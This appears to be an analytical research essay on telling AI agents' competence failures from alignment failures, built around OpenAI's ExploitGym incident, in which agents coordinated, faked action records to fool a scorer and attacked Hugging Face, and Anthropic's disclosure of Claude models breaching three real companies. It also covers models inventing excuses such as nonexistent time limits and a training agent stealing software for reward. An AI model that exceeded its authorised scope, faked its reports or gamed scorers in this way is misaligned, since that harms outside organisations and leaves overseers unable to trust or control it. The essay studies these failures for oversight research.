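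An investigation in August 2026 gives some idea of how reliable such analysis is. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts from an incident at OpenAI, many of them millions of tokens long. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They had six days, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

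When the model searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, it returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Another search found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the recorded result of an action, but it missed several others, including one by an agent at the centre of the incident. Estimates of the share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts ranged from 20% to about 50%, depending on how strictly the model applied the criteria.

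Some of the errors were systematic. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the code. A judge with this tendency would too often excuse failures as incompetence. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

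### Errors that make the work look better

If honest errors are equally likely to make work look better or worse, ten independent errors will all make it look better only about once in 1,000 cases. A long run of errors in the same direction therefore suggests that something is making that kind of error more likely.

Training may lead models to seek the appearance of success, a tendency that Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, calls "apparent-success-seeking." He sees it in current models, which often made excuses when an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, such as citing time limits that didn't exist. He doesn't think this amounts to intentional sabotage, and attributes it mostly to a jumble of motivations that did well in training. The tendency would be an alignment failure even if the agent didn't plan to deceive anyone.

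But an honest agent can also leave one-sided errors behind. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes, of which 50 visibly break the program and 50 leave it looking fine. The agent tests its work and repairs 45 of the visible mistakes but notices none of the others. Of the 55 that remain, 50 (91%) make the program look better than it is, even though the agent was only repairing what it could see.

The firm can reduce this problem by looking at errors that are equally hard to notice in both directions. If the agent reports how many old records it has imported, a count that is 300 too high is as hard to notice as one that is 300 too low. Counts that are nearly always too high would be much better evidence of a wrong aim than many undetected bugs would be.

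### Was the part that went wrong hard?

The most important question is whether the part of the run that went wrong was the difficult part. An agent may be unable to write the import module, but it can tell the firm in one sentence that the module is unfinished, and it can leave a forbidden system alone by doing nothing. The difficulty of the module directly excuses its absence, but it can excuse a false report or a forbidden act only if the agent also made some other mistake.

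The agent may have lost the instruction, as can happen when its context window fills up, or it may have misread its situation. Suppose the firm forbids changes to its live database, and the agent changes it, believing it is a test copy. Difficulty is a good excuse if the two databases have almost the same name, since telling them apart may be quite hard, but not if the agent's notes correctly identify the live one.

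If an agent can write "I couldn't finish this" but has learned not to, it doesn't lack the ability. Training has given it the wrong aim, so the failure is one of alignment. Someone might argue that the agent couldn't stop because training had made it so persistent, but that is a different excuse from the difficulty of the task.

This question can mislead too, because what is easy for a person may be hard for an agent, particularly if it has to judge whether a rule covers an unusual case. Evidence about what the agent understood also comes mainly from its written reasoning, which may leave out things it knew.

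The answer still deserves the most weight, because the other evidence may explain only why the task failed. An agent with a poor record on matched tasks can make an honest first error and then, in the same run, do something that neither the record nor the error excuses.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The incident that Wijk and colleagues investigated happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

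Difficulty is a good excuse for failing the assigned tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. The company also found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack as their tasks got harder and their reasoning got longer.

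But the agents didn't have to attack anyone. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used any other approach. The agents discussed this restriction at length, so few can have lost track of it. In the transcripts they sampled, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the task was meant to include attacking Hugging Face. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server". Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

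These transcripts correct a suggestion Fortune (2026) made in July, that the models might not have considered their work cheating. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may be right, but an agent that doesn't want to do damage can still know that it has no permission.

Restraint was rare, but some agents could recognise a limit and act on it, even on an extremely hard task. One judged the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another asked the group for permission to email a dataset's owner and request access, but dropped the idea after a third agent vetoed it because it might amount to manipulating a person.

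Failing to alert a human is easier to excuse than joining the attack, because agents could have stayed out of the attack without contacting anyone. The few agents that considered alerting a human never did, and some noted that they had no obvious way to reach one. But they didn't look for a way, which counts against them.

Other agents' messages might provide a better excuse. OpenAI trains its models to work together when it gives them a tool for doing so, and an agent might have honestly mistaken a request on the message board for a legitimate instruction. However, when GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it classified only 25 as responding to an assignment or a division of labour, and 97 as seeking information about the program that scored their work. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, but misunderstood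 instructions seem unlikely to account for most of the attack.

More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. This consistency would be stronger evidence of a shared wrong aim if the agents had acted independently, but most were copies of one model and they were reading one another's messages. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators received transcripts only from those that used the board or took part in the intrusion. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how often one of these agents would attack a company on its own.

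The agents did make at least one important mistake. They had worked out how to produce the correct flags without completing the tasks, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. Much of their effort, including their attempts to fake records of their actions, went into fooling this scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Their false belief was a competence failure, and without it they might never have attacked Hugging Face. But it explains only why they cheated so elaborately.

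The two investigations describe the agents' purpose differently. OpenAI says they were trying to find solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In the classification of 100 agents, about 60 had this as their main motive, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because 97 of the agents had some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records, so at least 86 had both. On either account, the agents were seeking a passing score by means that OpenAI had ruled out. In its summary of the findings, OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

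OpenAI attributes this behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its evidence from training suggests a more general problem. In one training exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The agent received a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often over part of a training run that contributed to the research model. Accidental slips should become rarer as training goes on, so this increase supports the explanation that the model had learned to cheat.

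After the incident, OpenAI also tested how often models would attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models used ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. If the tasks were the same, their difficulty can't explain the difference. But the standard software may have given the models fewer opportunities to attack, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments.

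Outsiders can't yet test the explanation based on training. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, so they couldn't restart runs or change one condition at a time. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. After the incident, METR had called for investigations of that question, according to The Decoder.

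### The breaches Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's announcement by reviewing its own security tests. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to a company statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

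In the tests, the models had to break into simulated networks and find hidden information. According to their prompts, they had no internet access. However, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test systems connected, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives details of the six runs involved.

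| Model | What it did | How it understood the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to its data | Eventually recognised that the company was probably real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Took real systems for part of the exercise |
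| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped |

Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than to an alignment failure. It found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own" (Financial Express, *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations*). It said the models had done what the tests asked, mostly while mistaken about whether their surroundings were real. It also conceded that their actions "fall short of ideal behavior" (Horne, 2026, *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*).

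The evidence supports much of this explanation. Anthropic had asked the Claude models to break into systems and had wrongly told them that they couldn't reach any real ones. The models got into the companies' systems with basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, so the hacking was probably well within their ability. The hard part for them was recognizing the boundary, whereas OpenAI's agents had a clear boundary but often impossible tasks. A model that sincerely believed it was attacking a simulation made a mistake under Shah and colleagues' definition, because it didn't know that its actions would harm anyone.

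This excuse weakens once a model has noticed that its target is probably real. In some of the Opus 4.7 runs, the model reasoned that the company must still be part of the exercise. That could have been an honest conclusion given the prompt, but it was also convenient because it let the model carry on. Anthropic could investigate by showing the same evidence to Opus 4.7 in a fresh session, with no task to complete, and asking whether the company is real. If the model usually says yes, the task was probably distorting its judgement. A misreading can't excuse what the model did in any run where it carried on while still believing the company was real.

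The internal research model stopped, which is some evidence that Opus 4.7 could have stopped too. But the comparison is imperfect, because Opus 4.7 was attacking a company with the same name as its target, while the research model had found a system unrelated to the exercise. The research model also stopped only after breaking in. It had begun its wide search because it couldn't reach its assigned target, so this obstacle seems to have led it beyond the task, much as impossible tasks did with OpenAI's agents.

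Anthropic found that no model had a goal of its own, but there could still have been an alignment failure. OpenAI's agents were also pursuing the goal of their test, and their conduct was misaligned because they knew the test didn't permit their methods. Whether the Claude models' conduct was misaligned likewise depends on what each model knew when it acted.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the rate at which Claude ignores such limits. Most of the runs may never have come near a real system. It would be more informative to know in how many runs the model had good reason to think it had reached a real system, and in how many of those it stopped.
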